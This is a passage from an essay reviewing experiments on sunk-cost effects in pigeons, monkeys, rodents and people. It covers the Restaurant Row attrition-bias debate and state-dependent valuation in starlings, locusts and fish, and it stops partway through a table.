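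The explanation fits monkeys less well. For *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, Julia Watzek and Sarah Brosnan trained monkeys to keep a cursor on a moving circle with a joystick. The monkey got a food pellet after 1 second on half the trials, 5 seconds on a quarter and 7 seconds on a quarter. If it let the circle go, a new trial began. A monkey that finishes every trial averages 3.5 seconds of tracking per pellet, while one that lets go whenever no pellet has come after 1 second averages 2. In the signalled condition, the background turned light grey after 1 second and dark grey after 5.

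The signal reduced the capuchins' odds of finishing a long trial to between 35% and 42% of their odds without it, but the rhesus monkeys' odds only to between 67% and 79%. Even with the signal, monkeys of both species finished at least a quarter of the long trials. So failing to notice that a trial was long cannot be the whole explanation for monkeys, unless they saw the background change and didn't learn what it meant. They did keep learning, quitting more of the long trials as the experiment went on, and this increase was larger with the signal.

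### What earlier training taught the animal

An animal that never tries the escape key can't learn what it would gain by quitting. Macaskill and Hackenberg gave the four pigeons that had persisted throughout a version of the task in which persisting took far more pecks. Grain still came after 10 pecks on half the trials, but the other trials required 160, 320 or 640. Finishing every trial took an average of 165 pecks per helping, while quitting after ten still took 21. All four birds stopped finishing long trials, several of them within a few sessions.

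The birds then repeated the earlier versions. In the original task, they now finished 1% to 3% of the long trials, down from at least 95%. Without a signal to help them, they quit after an average of 13 to 17 pecks instead of ten. At that rate they needed about 24 to 28 pecks per helping, so a single change in their experience removed most of the waste. Three of the four also quit in the doubled version, but only one did so consistently when the best moment to quit came after 40 pecks.

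The training evidently taught the birds when quitting saves pecks, rather than simply making them give up more easily. Macaskill and Hackenberg also gave them a version in which grain came after 10, 30 or 50 pecks, with probabilities of 3/12, 7/12 and 2/12. In this version, finishing every trial takes about 28 pecks per helping, while quitting after ten takes 43. All four birds finished at least 95% of the longer trials. The evidence would be stronger if other birds had gone through the same versions without the one that required many more pecks, since each bird met several other versions before it returned to the original.

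The monkeys' training may have had the opposite effect, by teaching them to persist. Before the test, each monkey had to earn the pellet on at least 80% of trials in two separate blocks, at durations that rose in stages to a maximum of 8 seconds. In training, the only way to get food was to track the circle to the end. When the test began, the monkeys finished most trials of every length, as they had learned to. Watzek and Brosnan doubt that training fully explains this persistence, because the monkeys went on to quit many of the long trials and because the amount of training a monkey had needed did not predict how often it finished. But every monkey had learned to persist, so comparing them with each other can't show what they would have done without that training.

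### Leaving one key for another

Persistence may also come from a reluctance to switch. In an experiment by Watanabe (2009), pigeons that had begun a 30-peck task on one key could finish it or switch to another key that needed only 10 pecks. Three of four tended to finish, even when that meant more pecking. However, only switching required them to move.

In *Sunk Cost*, Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe removed this difference by making pigeons move to a side key whether they finished the task or switched. Eight pigeons first pecked a center key 5 to 25 times. They then chose between a side key that let them complete a total of 30 pecks and another that always needed 15. When both needed 15, the birds chose to finish the original task 71% of the time. When finishing needed 20, they still chose it 44% of the time. Individual birds behaved rather differently. Five favored finishing, two chose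 more or less sensibly, and one just preferred a particular side.

In two further experiments, the birds made 10 pecks of a 30-peck task, then pecked a center key so that both options were the same distance away. They could then return to the first key for the remaining 20 pecks or switch to a key that needed 10. On average, the four birds in one experiment chose the 20 pecks 71% of the time, and the four in the other did so 77% of the time. Neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.07 in each), but all eight birds leaned toward finishing, which would happen only once in 256 times if each bird were equally likely to lean either way. All of them preferred the 10-peck key to the 30-peck one when they had not yet started on either.

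So the effort of moving can't explain why these birds stayed. They may still have been reluctant to leave the key they had been using, and their preference for finishing was stronger in these experiments than in the experiment that made them continue on a different key. Switching effort does seem to matter in other settings. In a lever-pressing version of Navarro and Fantino's task, rats quit less often when escaping took two presses instead of one, though the difference was only borderline significant.

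Pattison and colleagues also ran a control group of four pigeons. These birds made the same initial pecks on the 30-peck key as the others, but the number still required was drawn at random from 10, 15, 20 and 30, regardless of how many they had already made. All four strongly preferred to switch to the 10-peck key. Staying would have taken an average of 18.75 more pecks, slightly fewer than the 20 that the other birds accepted. If past effort or attachment to a key were enough to make a pigeon stay, these birds should have stayed too.

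The difference was that every peck had brought the grain closer for the birds that stayed. They may have learned to value tasks they had made progress on. This would usually help an animal, since a half-finished task needs less work than a new one of the same kind. It does harm only when something much quicker is available, as it was here.

### Past cost with the same future

Fujimaki and Sakagami came close to running the same-future, different-past test, which would reveal a direct effect of past effort. They taught pigeons that a yellow key needed 2 pecks for food and that a red key needed more, usually between 5 and 14, and adjusted the red key's requirement until each bird chose yellow more than 90% of the time. They then offered the same choice after the bird had made 20 pecks on a red key. To control for the passage of time, they also offered it after a green light had been on for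 about as long as 20 pecks took.

In the first two experiments, which used eight birds in total, earlier pecks on red did not produce a lasting preference for red in birds with no other relevant experience. One bird chose red after pecking on it when first tested, but not when the researchers repeated the test. We would expect a forward-looking animal to show no lasting preference.

Fujimaki and Sakagami then tried to create the effect through training. In their second experiment, birds had many trials in which 20 pecks on red and a few more earned food. After this training, none of them chose red after an investment. In the third, 10 pecks on red and a few more earned 6 seconds of access to food instead of the usual 3. Three of the four birds now preferred red after investing in it, but not when they had made no investment or had only seen the green light.

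Fujimaki and Sakagami conclude that past rewards for costly work can cause the sunk-cost fallacy. But the birds also had a forward-looking reason to choose red. Each session had 48 training trials in which ten pecks on red, followed by more pecks on red, led to a double helping, and only 8 test trials in which the same first ten pecks led to this choice. A bird that expected the double helping would also have chosen red, so the birds' mistake, if they made one, was to treat the test as another training trial. A mere habit of persisting should have appeared in the second experiment too, although the change from 20 pecks to 10 could also have made a difference.

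A direct effect of past cost seems more likely in *Sunk cost and work ethic effects reflect suboptimal choice*, where pigeons chose between two keys, sometimes after pecking the center key 35 times and sometimes without pecking it. After the 35 pecks, the birds tended to complete the task associated with the center key even when the other key needed fewer pecks. But when the work requirements were higher, they preferred the key associated with more work even when they had made no prior investment. The researchers conclude that pigeons generally prefer the option associated with more work, and that a prior investment strengthens this preference. White and Magalhães (2015), in *The sunk cost effect in pigeons and people*, likewise suggest that the effect may come from valuing a reward more when it follows harder work.

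Watzek and Brosnan compared monkeys that had the same tracking time left but had already spent different amounts. With 2 seconds left, for example, a monkey in a 5-second trial has spent 3 seconds and a monkey in a 7-second trial has spent 5. The monkeys were more likely to finish when they had spent more. This looks like a sunk-cost effect, but the two monkeys would expect the same time remaining only if they knew how long their trials were. After 3 seconds, a monkey that doesn't know can expect either 2 or 4 more, an average of 3. After 5 seconds, it can work out that exactly 2 remain, and in the signalled condition the dark grey background also signals this.

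| Time left | Expected by a monkey in a 5-second trial | Expected by a monkey in a 7-second trial |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5 | 3 |
| 3 seconds | 4 | 2 |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| 1 second | 2 | 1 |

In every row, the monkey that has tracked longer also has reason to expect its pellet sooner, so a forward-looking monkey would show the same pattern. A monkey still tracking after 5 seconds may also be better with the joystick or hungrier than one that stopped earlier. Because a trial ended whenever the cursor slipped off the circle, some apparent decisions to quit were probably accidents. The stronger evidence from this experiment is that monkeys kept finishing long trials after the first grey signal, when a new trial would have been quicker.

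### What persisting cost the animals

Pigeons that persisted made many unnecessary pecks but lost very little food. Macaskill and Hackenberg ended each session after 40 helpings of grain or 75 minutes. In the original version, a bird needed about 1,800 pecks to get its 40 helpings if it finished every trial, and 840 if it quit at the best moment. Both strategies produced the same amount of grain, and the researchers fed the birds after sessions to keep them at 85% of their free-feeding weight. Persistent birds sometimes ran out of time, but only in the version with the largest numbers of pecks. Fujimaki and Sakagami's birds typically took 8 to 14 seconds to make 20 pecks. At that speed, the 960 extra pecks take about 6 to 11 minutes, during which a pigeon in a test chamber has nothing else to do.

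Quitting could reduce the amount of food that rats and monkeys got. In one experiment with rats, each session had 60 trials. A sip of diluted condensed milk took 5 presses on 45 of the trials, 20 presses on 10 trials, and 50 presses on 5 trials. A rat that finished every trial would get 60 sips for 675 presses, or 11.25 presses per sip. A rat that quit after 5 unrewarded presses would need only 7 presses per sip, but it would get only 45 sips. Getting the other 15 sips would take 360 more presses, or 24 each. If a hungry rat thinks a sip is worth 24 presses, it should finish every trial.

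The rats finished about 80% of the 20-press trials and more than half of the 50-press trials. In a later experiment, two thirds of trials needed 10 presses and the rest needed a larger number that the experimenters varied. The rats finished almost 90% of these longer trials when they needed up to 40 presses, and about half when they needed 50 or more. The experimenters considered it a mistake to finish trials that needed 30 presses or more, because quitting them gives more milk per press. But a rat that was willing to make 30 further presses for a sip, and reluctant to make 40, would behave in much the same way. Rats quit long trials more often when short ones were common, which the experimenters took as evidence that the effort per sip matters to them, though the total amount of milk could matter too.

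The monkeys had the same incentive to persist. Each had 960 trials with the signal and 960 without it. In each condition, finishing every trial would earn 960 pellets, and letting go after 1 second every time would earn half as many. The monkeys could stop for the day whenever they liked and may never have noticed that the number of trials was limited. But it is hard to call their persistence wasteful without knowing whether they were trying to save time or get as many pellets as possible from each trial.

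Species differ less than these complications might suggest. Watzek and Brosnan cite a 2016 cross-species review by Magalhães and White to support the claim that humans are not the only animals to show the effect. They summarize the experiments as showing that pigeons and rats persist when the work remaining is uncertain, and that the effect weakens or disappears when persisting takes far more work than quitting. In *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, for instance, Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012) found that their birds persisted when this increased the average number of pecks only slightly. There are exceptions. Yáñez, Bouzas and Orduña (2017) reported that rats behaved optimally in a sunk-cost task. In waiting tasks where a sound indicates the time remaining, mice, rats and humans still become more likely to stay the longer they have waited.

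Navarro and Fantino's task provides only weak evidence against the claim that selection produces coherent agents. A pigeon that makes 45 pecks for what it could get with 21 follows a dominated plan if it cares only about grain and effort. But waste counts against coherence only if the animal could have known about it, and Navarro and Fantino's birds quit after ten pecks as long as a color change marked the bad trials. Macaskill and Hackenberg's pigeons quit bad trials without any signal once they had learned what the escape key did. Selection appears to have given pigeons the ability to quit a losing task but not to count their own pecks exactly, which a wild pigeon would rarely need to do.

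The error is harder to explain away in Pattison and colleagues' birds, which had at least 30 sessions of practice and still tended to make 20 pecks when 10 would have earned the same grain. Their choices also shifted with the number of pecks left, so they had some idea of how much work remained. The extra 10 pecks took perhaps 4 to 7 seconds. Nothing on the keys marked how many pecks remained, so a signal might have prevented this loss.

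Signals did not remove the monkeys' persistence, but by persisting they could lose at most 1.5 seconds of tracking per pellet, minus the time needed to catch a new circle. Watzek and Brosnan expect that monkeys would stop persisting if the long trials lasted 15 or 30 seconds. If the short trials stayed at 1 second and the monkeys still persisted, they would lose far more time per pellet, and their persistence would be much harder to explain as a rule that is good enough when mistakes waste little time.

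## Waiting-time experiments in mice, rats and humans and the dispute over what they show

Pigeons and monkeys in the quitting tasks often had to guess how much work remained. David Redish's laboratory at the University of Minnesota has used waiting tasks in which the animal can know how long the wait will be, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for staying too long.

In an early experiment, Wikenheiser and Redish sent rats around a circular track with three evenly spaced feeders. Each feeder had its own delay, fixed for the session, and a rat could wait for the food or run on. If a lap takes 6 seconds of running and the delays are 2, 10 and 30 seconds, a rat that waits only at the first feeder gets a helping every 8 seconds. If it also waits at the second, it gets two helpings every 18 seconds, or one every 9, and if it waits at all three, it gets one every 16. In all six sets of delays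 the experiment used, a rat would have gained food fastest by waiting only at the feeder with the shortest delay. The rats nearly always waited at the medium-delay feeder too, and often at the slowest.

Wikenheiser and Redish suspected that running to a feeder made a rat reluctant to leave without eating, so they estimated how strong this reluctance was in each type of session. The rats ran the same distance between feeders in every session, so a reluctance based only on the energy of running should not have changed, but it was stronger when waiting meant giving up more food elsewhere. Wikenheiser and Redish concluded that rats count sunk costs, and that these costs include something about the rewards available as well as the energy spent. But the experiment never compared the same wait after two different runs, as the same-future, different-past test requires. It shows that the rats were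 too patient, and a strong dislike of leaving food behind would make them too patient even without a sunk-cost effect.

### Restaurant Row and Web-Surf

Restaurant Row, a later task from the same laboratory, comes closer to that test. A mouse or rat runs around a loop of four "restaurants", each with its own flavor of pellet. When it arrives at one, the pitch of a tone indicates the wait for a pellet, a random time between 1 and 30 seconds. In one version, the animal first enters an offer zone, where the tone stays the same and it can take as long as it likes to decide. The countdown begins when it enters the wait zone. It can still leave, but it then loses the offer. Sessions have a fixed length, so waiting for one pellet leaves less time for others.

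Web-Surf is a version of the task for people, who collect short videos instead of pellets. In *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021) gave participants 30 minutes to watch four-second clips of kittens, dancing, landscapes and bike accidents. A download bar showed the wait for each clip and started to shrink only when the participant accepted.

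In 2018, Brian Sweis, Redish and colleagues reported testing 32 mice, 10 rats and 65 students, and found that all three groups were more likely to keep waiting if they had already waited longer, even with the same time left. Suppose a rat accepts a 15-second offer and has waited 5 seconds. On another lap, it accepts a 25-second offer at the same restaurant and has waited 15 seconds. Both times the same pellet is 10 seconds away, and the tone indicates this. A forward-looking rat in the same condition should be equally likely to stay both times.

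Time in the offer zone had no such effect, although it used up the same limited session time. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, take this as a sign that animals start counting the time they have spent only once they have committed themselves. The result also seems to rule out some simpler explanations. If waiting made the food more attractive just because the animal had gone longer without eating, time in the offer zone should have had the same effect.

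Each animal has a rough threshold for each flavor, say 18 seconds, and usually accepts shorter waits and refuses longer ones. A perfect chooser would never quit after accepting a 15-second offer, because the remaining wait only gets shorter. If it accepted a 25-second offer by mistake, it would quit at once, but it would stay if it noticed the mistake only when 10 seconds remained. All three species sometimes quit waits that were well worth finishing, even though nothing about the offer had changed. The experiment depends on these quits, so any explanation of the 2018 result has to account for them.

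### How a chooser that ignores sunk costs could produce the same result

*Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2021) explains the quitting by supposing that an animal's willingness to wait varies.

1. When an offer arrives, the animal has some willingness to wait, measured in seconds. It averages 18 but varies from one offer to the next, with a standard deviation of 5.
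2. The animal accepts the offer if its willingness is greater than the wait.
3. During each second of waiting, its willingness rises or falls by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3.
4. The animal quits if its willingness drops below the time remaining. Otherwise it gets the reward.

None of the steps uses the time already spent. But when Ott and colleagues simulated a million trials, animals that had waited longer were more likely to finish than others with the same time remaining. Two trials show how this happens. For simplicity, suppose the animal's willingness stays constant until 10 seconds remain, then falls by 9 over the next two seconds.

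| | 15-second offer | 25-second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness when the offer arrives | 16, so it accepts | 26, so it accepts |
| With 10 seconds left | Has waited 5, willingness still 16 | Has waited 15, willingness still 26 |
| With 8 seconds left | Willingness 7, so it quits | Willingness 17, so it stays |

The second animal stayed because it had been keen enough to accept a 25-second offer, not because it had already waited 15 seconds. The first animal would have refused that offer. In the model, an animal accepts about 73% of 15-second offers, and its average willingness to wait on those it accepts is about 20 seconds. It accepts only about 8% of 25-second offers, and its average willingness on those is about 27 seconds.

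This is an attrition bias, which arises when the cases still under observation differ systematically from those that dropped out. In a drug trial, for example, the drug will seem to work better than it does if the patients who feel worst stop coming. Ott and colleagues give the example of an economist who queues for coffee before work. If she is still in line after a long wait, she probably wanted coffee badly to begin with, so she is more likely to stay until she reaches the counter, even if she ignores the time she has already waited.

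The bias also continues after the animal accepts. Animals whose willingness drifts downward tend to quit, so those still waiting after 15 seconds are more likely to be ones whose willingness happened to drift upward. Ott and colleagues show that this effect doesn't depend on their particular model. If an animal's valuation of an offer varies for any reason, such as stress, lapses of attention or chance, and the animal quits when that valuation gets too low, those that have waited longest will on average value the reward more.

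The model also fits the offer-zone result. An animal can accept a long offer quickly or hesitate over a short one, so a long time in the offer zone need not mean that it was especially willing to wait. If decision time is unrelated to the chance of finishing, the model produces no effect in the offer zone. Both accounts therefore predict the finding that seemed to support sunk costs most strongly.

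Ott and colleagues also point out that animals mostly quit early in a wait, as the model predicts, and that the apparent effect grows with the time waited. They conclude that direct evidence of sunk-cost sensitivity in animals is still lacking. They raise the same doubt about the joystick experiment with capuchins and rhesus monkeys, which applies equally to the lever-pressing mice in *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*.

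### The reply

Redish's group first responded in *Sunk cost sensitivity in mice, rats, and humans on the Restaurant Row* (Redish, Sweis and colleagues, 2021), where they rejected the model as an explanation. They make more use of the model in their fuller 2022 reply. There they accept that it produces both an attrition bias and something that looks like a sunk-cost effect, but deny that one causes the other.

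The reply first changes the simulated animal so that it accepts every offer. This removes the selection at the offer stage, but the apparent sunk-cost effect remains and, if anything, grows. However, the change leaves the quitting rule in place. An animal with a willingness of 16 now accepts a 25-second offer, but one second later it compares 16 with the 24 seconds remaining and almost certainly quits. The animals still waiting after 15 seconds are almost the same ones as before, because the others quit a second or two after accepting instead of declining the offer. Accepting everything also lowers the success rate of animals that have only just begun to wait, because many of them are about to quit. The researchers use this success rate as the baseline for measuring the effect, which would explain why the effect grows.

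Redish and colleagues then ran the model with 36 combinations of its two sources of randomness, the initial variation in willingness and the drift during the wait. They found no linear relationship between the sizes of the attrition bias and the apparent sunk-cost effect, and concluded that the bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

But they measured only how much initial willingness differed between animals that had waited a long time and those that had not. If every animal starts equally willing and only the drift varies, this measure shows no bias, even though animals whose willingness drifts downward still drop out. If there is no drift, animals that accept an offer never quit, so there is no effect to measure even though their initial willingness differs. The lack of a relationship is therefore weak evidence against the argument by Ott and colleagues, which covers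 selection from both initial willingness and drift.

Redish and colleagues also argue that the model has a sunk-cost mechanism hidden in its quitting rule. The animal quits when its willingness to wait drops below a threshold. That threshold falls by one second per second, so the gap between the two widens the longer the animal waits, which they say makes the model directly sensitive to time spent. To test this, they held the threshold at the original offer for the whole wait, and the sunk-cost effect weakened. When they made the threshold rise by one second per second, the effect reversed.

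The falling level, though, is just the time remaining, and a forward-looking animal should find it easier to stay as the reward gets closer. The original offer is the time remaining plus the time spent, so an animal that uses it as its quitting level treats past waiting as a reason to leave. With 10 seconds to go, it needs a willingness of 15 to stay if it has waited 5 seconds, and 25 if it has waited 15. A level that rises from the original offer counts the time spent twice. These changes show that a rule biased against past costs can offset the selection effect, but they give no reason to think that the original rule was biased in favor of them.

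Redish and colleagues make a stronger case when they compare the model with individual animals. They used how sharply each animal distinguished good offers from bad ones to estimate how much its willingness varied. They then compared the model with the animals on the size of the apparent sunk-cost effect and on how quickly the chance of finishing fell as the offered wait got longer. Across two groups of mouse data and three of rat data, the model got the size of the effect significantly wrong in only two of the five groups, but it got the fall in the chance of finishing significantly wrong in all five.

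This counts against the specific model, which Ott and colleagues call a simple toy model in the journal version of their paper, but less against their broader point. An animal's willingness to wait might drift more slowly than in the model, or change with satiety, and the animals still waiting would remain a selected group. But no one has fitted a version that matches the observed quitting, so it is unclear whether selection explains all of the effect or only part of it.

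### Where the effect appears, and when it disappears

Redish and colleagues also report that in mice, rats and people tested online, having waited longer made a difference mainly while the time remaining was above the individual's own threshold. Once it fell below, the effect largely disappeared. (In the 65 students from 2018, the difference was not significant.) So an animal with a threshold of 18 seconds might show little effect in the comparison with 10 seconds left. A better test would compare a rat that has waited 2 seconds with one that has waited 8, when both have 20 seconds left.

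They explain this as a reluctance to admit a mistake. An animal that has accepted a wait it would normally refuse must either quit and lose the time it has spent or keep waiting for a bad deal, and the more time it has spent, the more it would lose by quitting. But their own simulation of the model by Ott and colleagues shows the same concentration. This is expected because an animal with a short time left rarely quits, and if nearly every animal finishes, those that have waited longer can't finish much more often.

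If the effect is real, this is also where it would waste time. Suppose an animal has a threshold of 18 seconds and accepts a 30-second offer. After 6 seconds it has 24 left, so staying takes 6 seconds more than the pellet is worth to it. After 12 seconds it has 18 left, and staying wastes nothing. Because no offer is longer than 30 seconds, the possible loss shrinks as the time already spent grows. The fox that dug through the frozen layer could lose more and more if it kept meeting new obstacles. In Restaurant Row no new obstacles appear during a wait, so even a strong sunk-cost effect would waste at most a few seconds on each bad offer.

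Kazinka and colleagues found that distraction removes the effect in people. They analyzed data from 259 online participants who did the usual task and 280 who also had to click a button whenever it changed shade, every 7 to 10 seconds during the wait. They had added the button to check that people were paying attention, but it seems to have distracted them from the countdown. In the usual task, people who had already waited longer were more likely to finish the wait, and this difference appeared after about 5 seconds. With the button, the time they had already waited made no difference.

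This could mean that people have to notice the time passing before they can count it as a cost. Redish and colleagues suggest something similar for animals, that the countdown itself becomes a signal that motivates them to stay. But the button also made people quit less often, after 1.3% of accepted offers compared with 3.1% in the usual version. If people with something else to do reconsider less often, their willingness has fewer chances to fall below the time remaining, so fewer drop out and those who remain are a less selected group. With so few quitting, even a real sunk-cost effect would be hard to detect. The result fits both accounts, as does the finding that people enjoyed the videos equally in both versions.

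Several other findings also fit both accounts. Redish and colleagues report that the effect was weaker in rats that knew in advance how long each restaurant's wait would be. These rats also made more consistent choices, which left less variation for attrition to act on. In versions of Restaurant Row without a separate offer zone, the effect took several seconds to appear. Redish and colleagues think the rats spent those seconds deciding whether to commit, and began counting only afterward. Attrition could also explain the delay, because animals in these versions did not quit during the first few seconds, and attrition can't make the remaining animals keener until some have quit.

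They also examined whether those first seconds count once an animal decides to stay. The rat data favored a model in which they don't, and the mouse data favored one in which they do. The differences are small. For the rats, the better curve explained about 13% of the variation and a straight line about 4%, with one outlier excluded.

Later work has repeated the pattern without resolving the dispute. The mice in *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* (2025) showed it too, and time in the offer zone again had no effect. The pattern appeared only once offers ranged up to 30 seconds, not while the maximum was 15. An attrition bias would also produce this difference, since animals have little reason to refuse or abandon offers that are all fairly short. The researchers also used a virus to introduce an RNA molecule, LINC00473, into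 the prefrontal cortex of some of the mice, which strengthened the pattern in females and weakened it in males. This shows that the pattern depends on how the brain handles the decision, but the treatment could have changed either how much past time mattered or how much the animals' willingness to wait varied.

### Whether waiting makes an animal more willing

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of sunk-cost sensitivity. Redish and colleagues say that if an agent is less likely to quit the longer it has waited, this is "the literal definition" of the effect. By that definition, both Ott and colleagues' simulated animals and the economist in the coffee line show the effect. Ott and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that the time spent itself influence the decision.

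The narrower definition is the one that matters for whether an animal's choices are forward-looking. In the model, two animals with the same willingness and the same time remaining have the same chance of finishing, however long each has already waited. Learning how long each has waited would improve an observer's prediction only because the observer can't see its willingness. Past time doesn't affect the animals' choices, so the only possible objection on grounds of coherence is to their random changes of mind.

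Measuring an animal's willingness to wait and checking whether the time already waited still matters would not be enough to rule out a sunk-cost effect, though. Ott and colleagues suggest measuring willingness by interrupting the animal at random moments and offering it a smaller reward for giving up the wait. An animal that leaves for a very small reward evidently doesn't value the pellet very highly. But a real sunk-cost effect might work by raising the animal's willingness, and Ott and colleagues simulate one by adding one second of willingness for every second waited. The animal's current willingness would then account for its choice, and the time already waited would seem to make no further difference.

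The two accounts therefore differ on whether waiting makes an animal more willing to keep waiting or only shows that it was already very willing. To test this, an experimenter has to set how long each animal waits independently of how willing it was to begin with.

### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

Ott and colleagues propose replacing the countdown at a random moment during the wait with a new one, chosen at random between 0 and 30 seconds. Animals that had waited 5 seconds and animals that had waited 15 could then both have, say, 20 seconds left, and the time left would not depend on the time already waited. In a simulation, the apparent effect disappeared when the animals had no sunk-cost mechanism and returned when Ott and colleagues added the extra second of willingness to wait for each second waited.

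As they acknowledge, this relies on the animal judging the new offer afresh, with no memory of the old one. That is a strong assumption. A rat that is waiting because it is hungry or likes banana pellets will still be hungry or like banana pellets when the tone changes. Rats that have already waited 15 seconds will still tend to be keener than rats that have waited 5, because the less keen ones will have left.

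A stricter version would prevent the rats from leaving at first. Every trial could begin with the same 15-second offer. Once the rat accepts, a door closes behind it and stays shut for either 5 or 15 seconds, chosen at random. The countdown freezes or changes meanwhile so that the rat doesn't get its pellet early. Then the tone changes to signal a new wait, also chosen at random, and the door opens. Because the same kind of rat accepts in both groups and none can drop out before the comparison, any difference between the groups must come from the time spent in the wait zone.

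Even here, the model by Ott and colleagues predicts a small difference between rats held for shorter and longer times, and its direction depends on the length of the new wait. Drift doesn't change the average willingness of the rats behind the door, but the longer it continues, the more the rats differ from one another. With the model's numbers, about 91% of rats held for 5 seconds would still be willing to wait another 10 seconds when the door opened, compared with about 80% of those held for 15. For a new wait of 28 seconds, the order would reverse, with about 15% willing after the shorter hold and 26% after the longer one. A sunk-cost effect that raised every rat's willingness would make the rats held longer more likely to stay for both waits, or at least shift both comparisons in that direction.

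A rat behind a closed door cannot leave, so the experiment could miss an effect that depends on the rat repeatedly choosing to keep waiting. Redish and colleagues' account requires only that the animal has committed itself, so it predicts that the longer hold would increase staying, but that holding a rat in the offer zone, before it has accepted an offer, would not. If both holds had the same effect, the cause would more likely be something that builds up with time alone, such as hunger, than the time the rat had invested in that pellet.

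## Why animals come to prefer food that cost them more

The experiment with the closed door would test whether waiting for a reward raises its value during the wait. In starlings, locusts and fish, past hardship has a more lasting effect. They come to prefer food they once worked hard for, or first ate when hungry, and still prefer it when it takes no work and they have just eaten. In *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (2022), Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro trace the leading explanation to Daniel Bernoulli, who pointed out in 1738 that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man.

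### What a meal is worth

Let s stand for an animal's condition, such as its energy reserves. (Earlier sections used s for what an agent had already spent.) Let U(s) be the number of descendants the animal can expect in that condition. A meal that adds g to its reserves is then worth U(s + g) − U(s). U usually rises steeply at first and then flattens, because a little fat can save a starving bird but hardly matters to a plump one. Where U flattens, the same meal is worth more to a needier animal.

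Suppose U(s) is the square root of s and a meal adds 24 units. If a starling has 1 unit left, the meal raises U from √1 = 1 to √25 = 5, a gain of 4. If it has 25 units, the meal raises U from √25 = 5 to √49 = 7, a gain of 2.

State-dependent valuation adds the claim that the animal remembers the improvement. A starling that was starving when it first ate red berries remembers them as worth about 4, and it chooses by that value even when it is no longer starving.

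Effort can have the same effect as hunger because it worsens the animal's condition. For example, if a starling starts with 25 units of reserves and flies to a 24-unit meal, it has 1 unit left when it arrives if the flight uses 24 units, and 16 left if the flight uses 9.

| | Hard flight | Easy flight |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves after the flight | 1 | 16 |
| Reserves after the meal | 25 | 40 |
| Improvement from the meal alone | 5 − 1 = 4 | 6.3 − 4 = 2.3 |
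| Change over the whole trip | 5 − 5 = 0 | 6.3 − 5 = 1.3 |

The easy trip leaves the bird better off overall, but the meal improves its condition more after the hard trip. The bird will therefore prefer the food that took more work only if it judges each food by how much its condition improved after the food came into view, and ignores the flight. If it counted the flight against the food, it would prefer the meal that took less work.

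### Identical food, different histories

Kacelnik and Barnaby Marsh tested this in *Cost can increase preference in starlings* (2002). On some trials a starling had to make 16 one-metre flights to get access to a colored key, and on others it had to make only 4 for a key of another color. Pecking either key produced the same food. The experimenters then offered both keys at once, with no flying beforehand, and most of the birds preferred the color that had required 16 flights.

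Some psychologists call this kind of preference a "work ethic". Kacelnik and colleagues object that the birds chose to get the food that had usually come after hard work, but without working for it. An animal that valued work for its own sake would be unlikely to do that.

Hunger during learning can produce the preference even when the food takes no extra effort to get. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, taught twelve wild-caught starlings to peck two keys that gave identical food. The birds learned to use one key when they were hungry and the other after they had eaten, and they got food from each equally often. When the two keys later appeared together, the birds preferred the one they had learned to use while hungry.

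*Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) describes a similar experiment on desert locusts by Lorena Pompilio, Spence Behmer and Kacelnik. The locusts encountered peppermint-flavored grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavored grass when they were less hungry, and later preferred peppermint. When the experimenters swapped the flavors, the locusts preferred lemon, so they did not simply like mint more. Locusts are only distantly related to starlings and have a quite different nervous system. The researchers think valuing food in this way is probably a good solution to a common problem of choice, whether it evolved more than once or comes from a shared ancestor.

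Fish show the preference too. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* discusses an experiment in which fish learned one action for food when they were hungry and another when they were nearly full. They preferred the action they had learned when hungry, whether or not they were hungry during the test. In many models of learning, an animal adjusts its estimate of an option's value by the difference between the reward it got and the reward it expected. The paper proposes that hunger increases this difference, so the estimate also reflects how hungry the animal was when it learned. Dopamine responses fit this proposal, since they are stronger to a food signal that the animal learned in a depleted state.

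These preferences left none of the animals worse off, because the two keys, flavors or actions led to equally good food. A coherent agent can choose either of two equally good options. To test whether an animal's memory of past need leads it to choose worse food, an experimenter has to make the favored food worse than the alternative.

### Waiting longer for the favored food

In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* (Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2005), starlings learned about two keys that gave the same food after a delay. They learned about one key after they had eaten, and its delay was always 10 seconds. They learned about the other when they were hungry, and its delay was 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment.

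When both delays were 10 seconds, the birds strongly preferred the key from their hungry sessions. Their preference weakened as that key's delay grew, and disappeared at 17.5 seconds. At delays in between, they still somewhat preferred the slower key. The birds had learned the delays correctly, and they made the same choices whether or not they were hungry at the test.

The birds' indifference at 17.5 seconds gives a rough measure of how much more they valued the food they had eaten when hungry. Starlings often choose between foods as if dividing the value of each by its delay. If these birds did so, they valued that food 17.5 / 10 = 1.75 times as much as the same food eaten after a meal. In the square-root example, the food was worth twice as much.

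The preference also made the birds wait longer for food. At 17.5 seconds, a bird that picked each key half the time waited 13.75 seconds on average for food it could have had in 10. A bird that always picked the 15-second key would have waited an extra 5 seconds for each meal. If a minute passes between meals, as in another of the Oxford group's experiments, those 5 seconds lower its rate of feeding by about 7%.

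This result comes much closer to violating the coherence arguments than the results of the experiments with equal delays. The food and the birds' condition at the test were the same for both keys, and the birds had the information they needed. If a bird cares only about food and time, preferring the slower key is a dominated plan, unless its memory of having been hungry counts as part of its condition.

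### Good food in bad company

An option's surroundings can change its remembered value even when the bird is no hungrier and has done no extra work. In Pompilio and Kacelnik (2009), *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, starlings learned about four keys, one at a time, in two separate settings. One setting had a 5-second key and a 10-second key, and the other had a different 10-second key and a 20-second key. The experimenters then paired keys that the birds had never seen together. For one of these tests, the poorer setting had 14- and 28-second keys instead.

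| Choice | How each key ranked in its own setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
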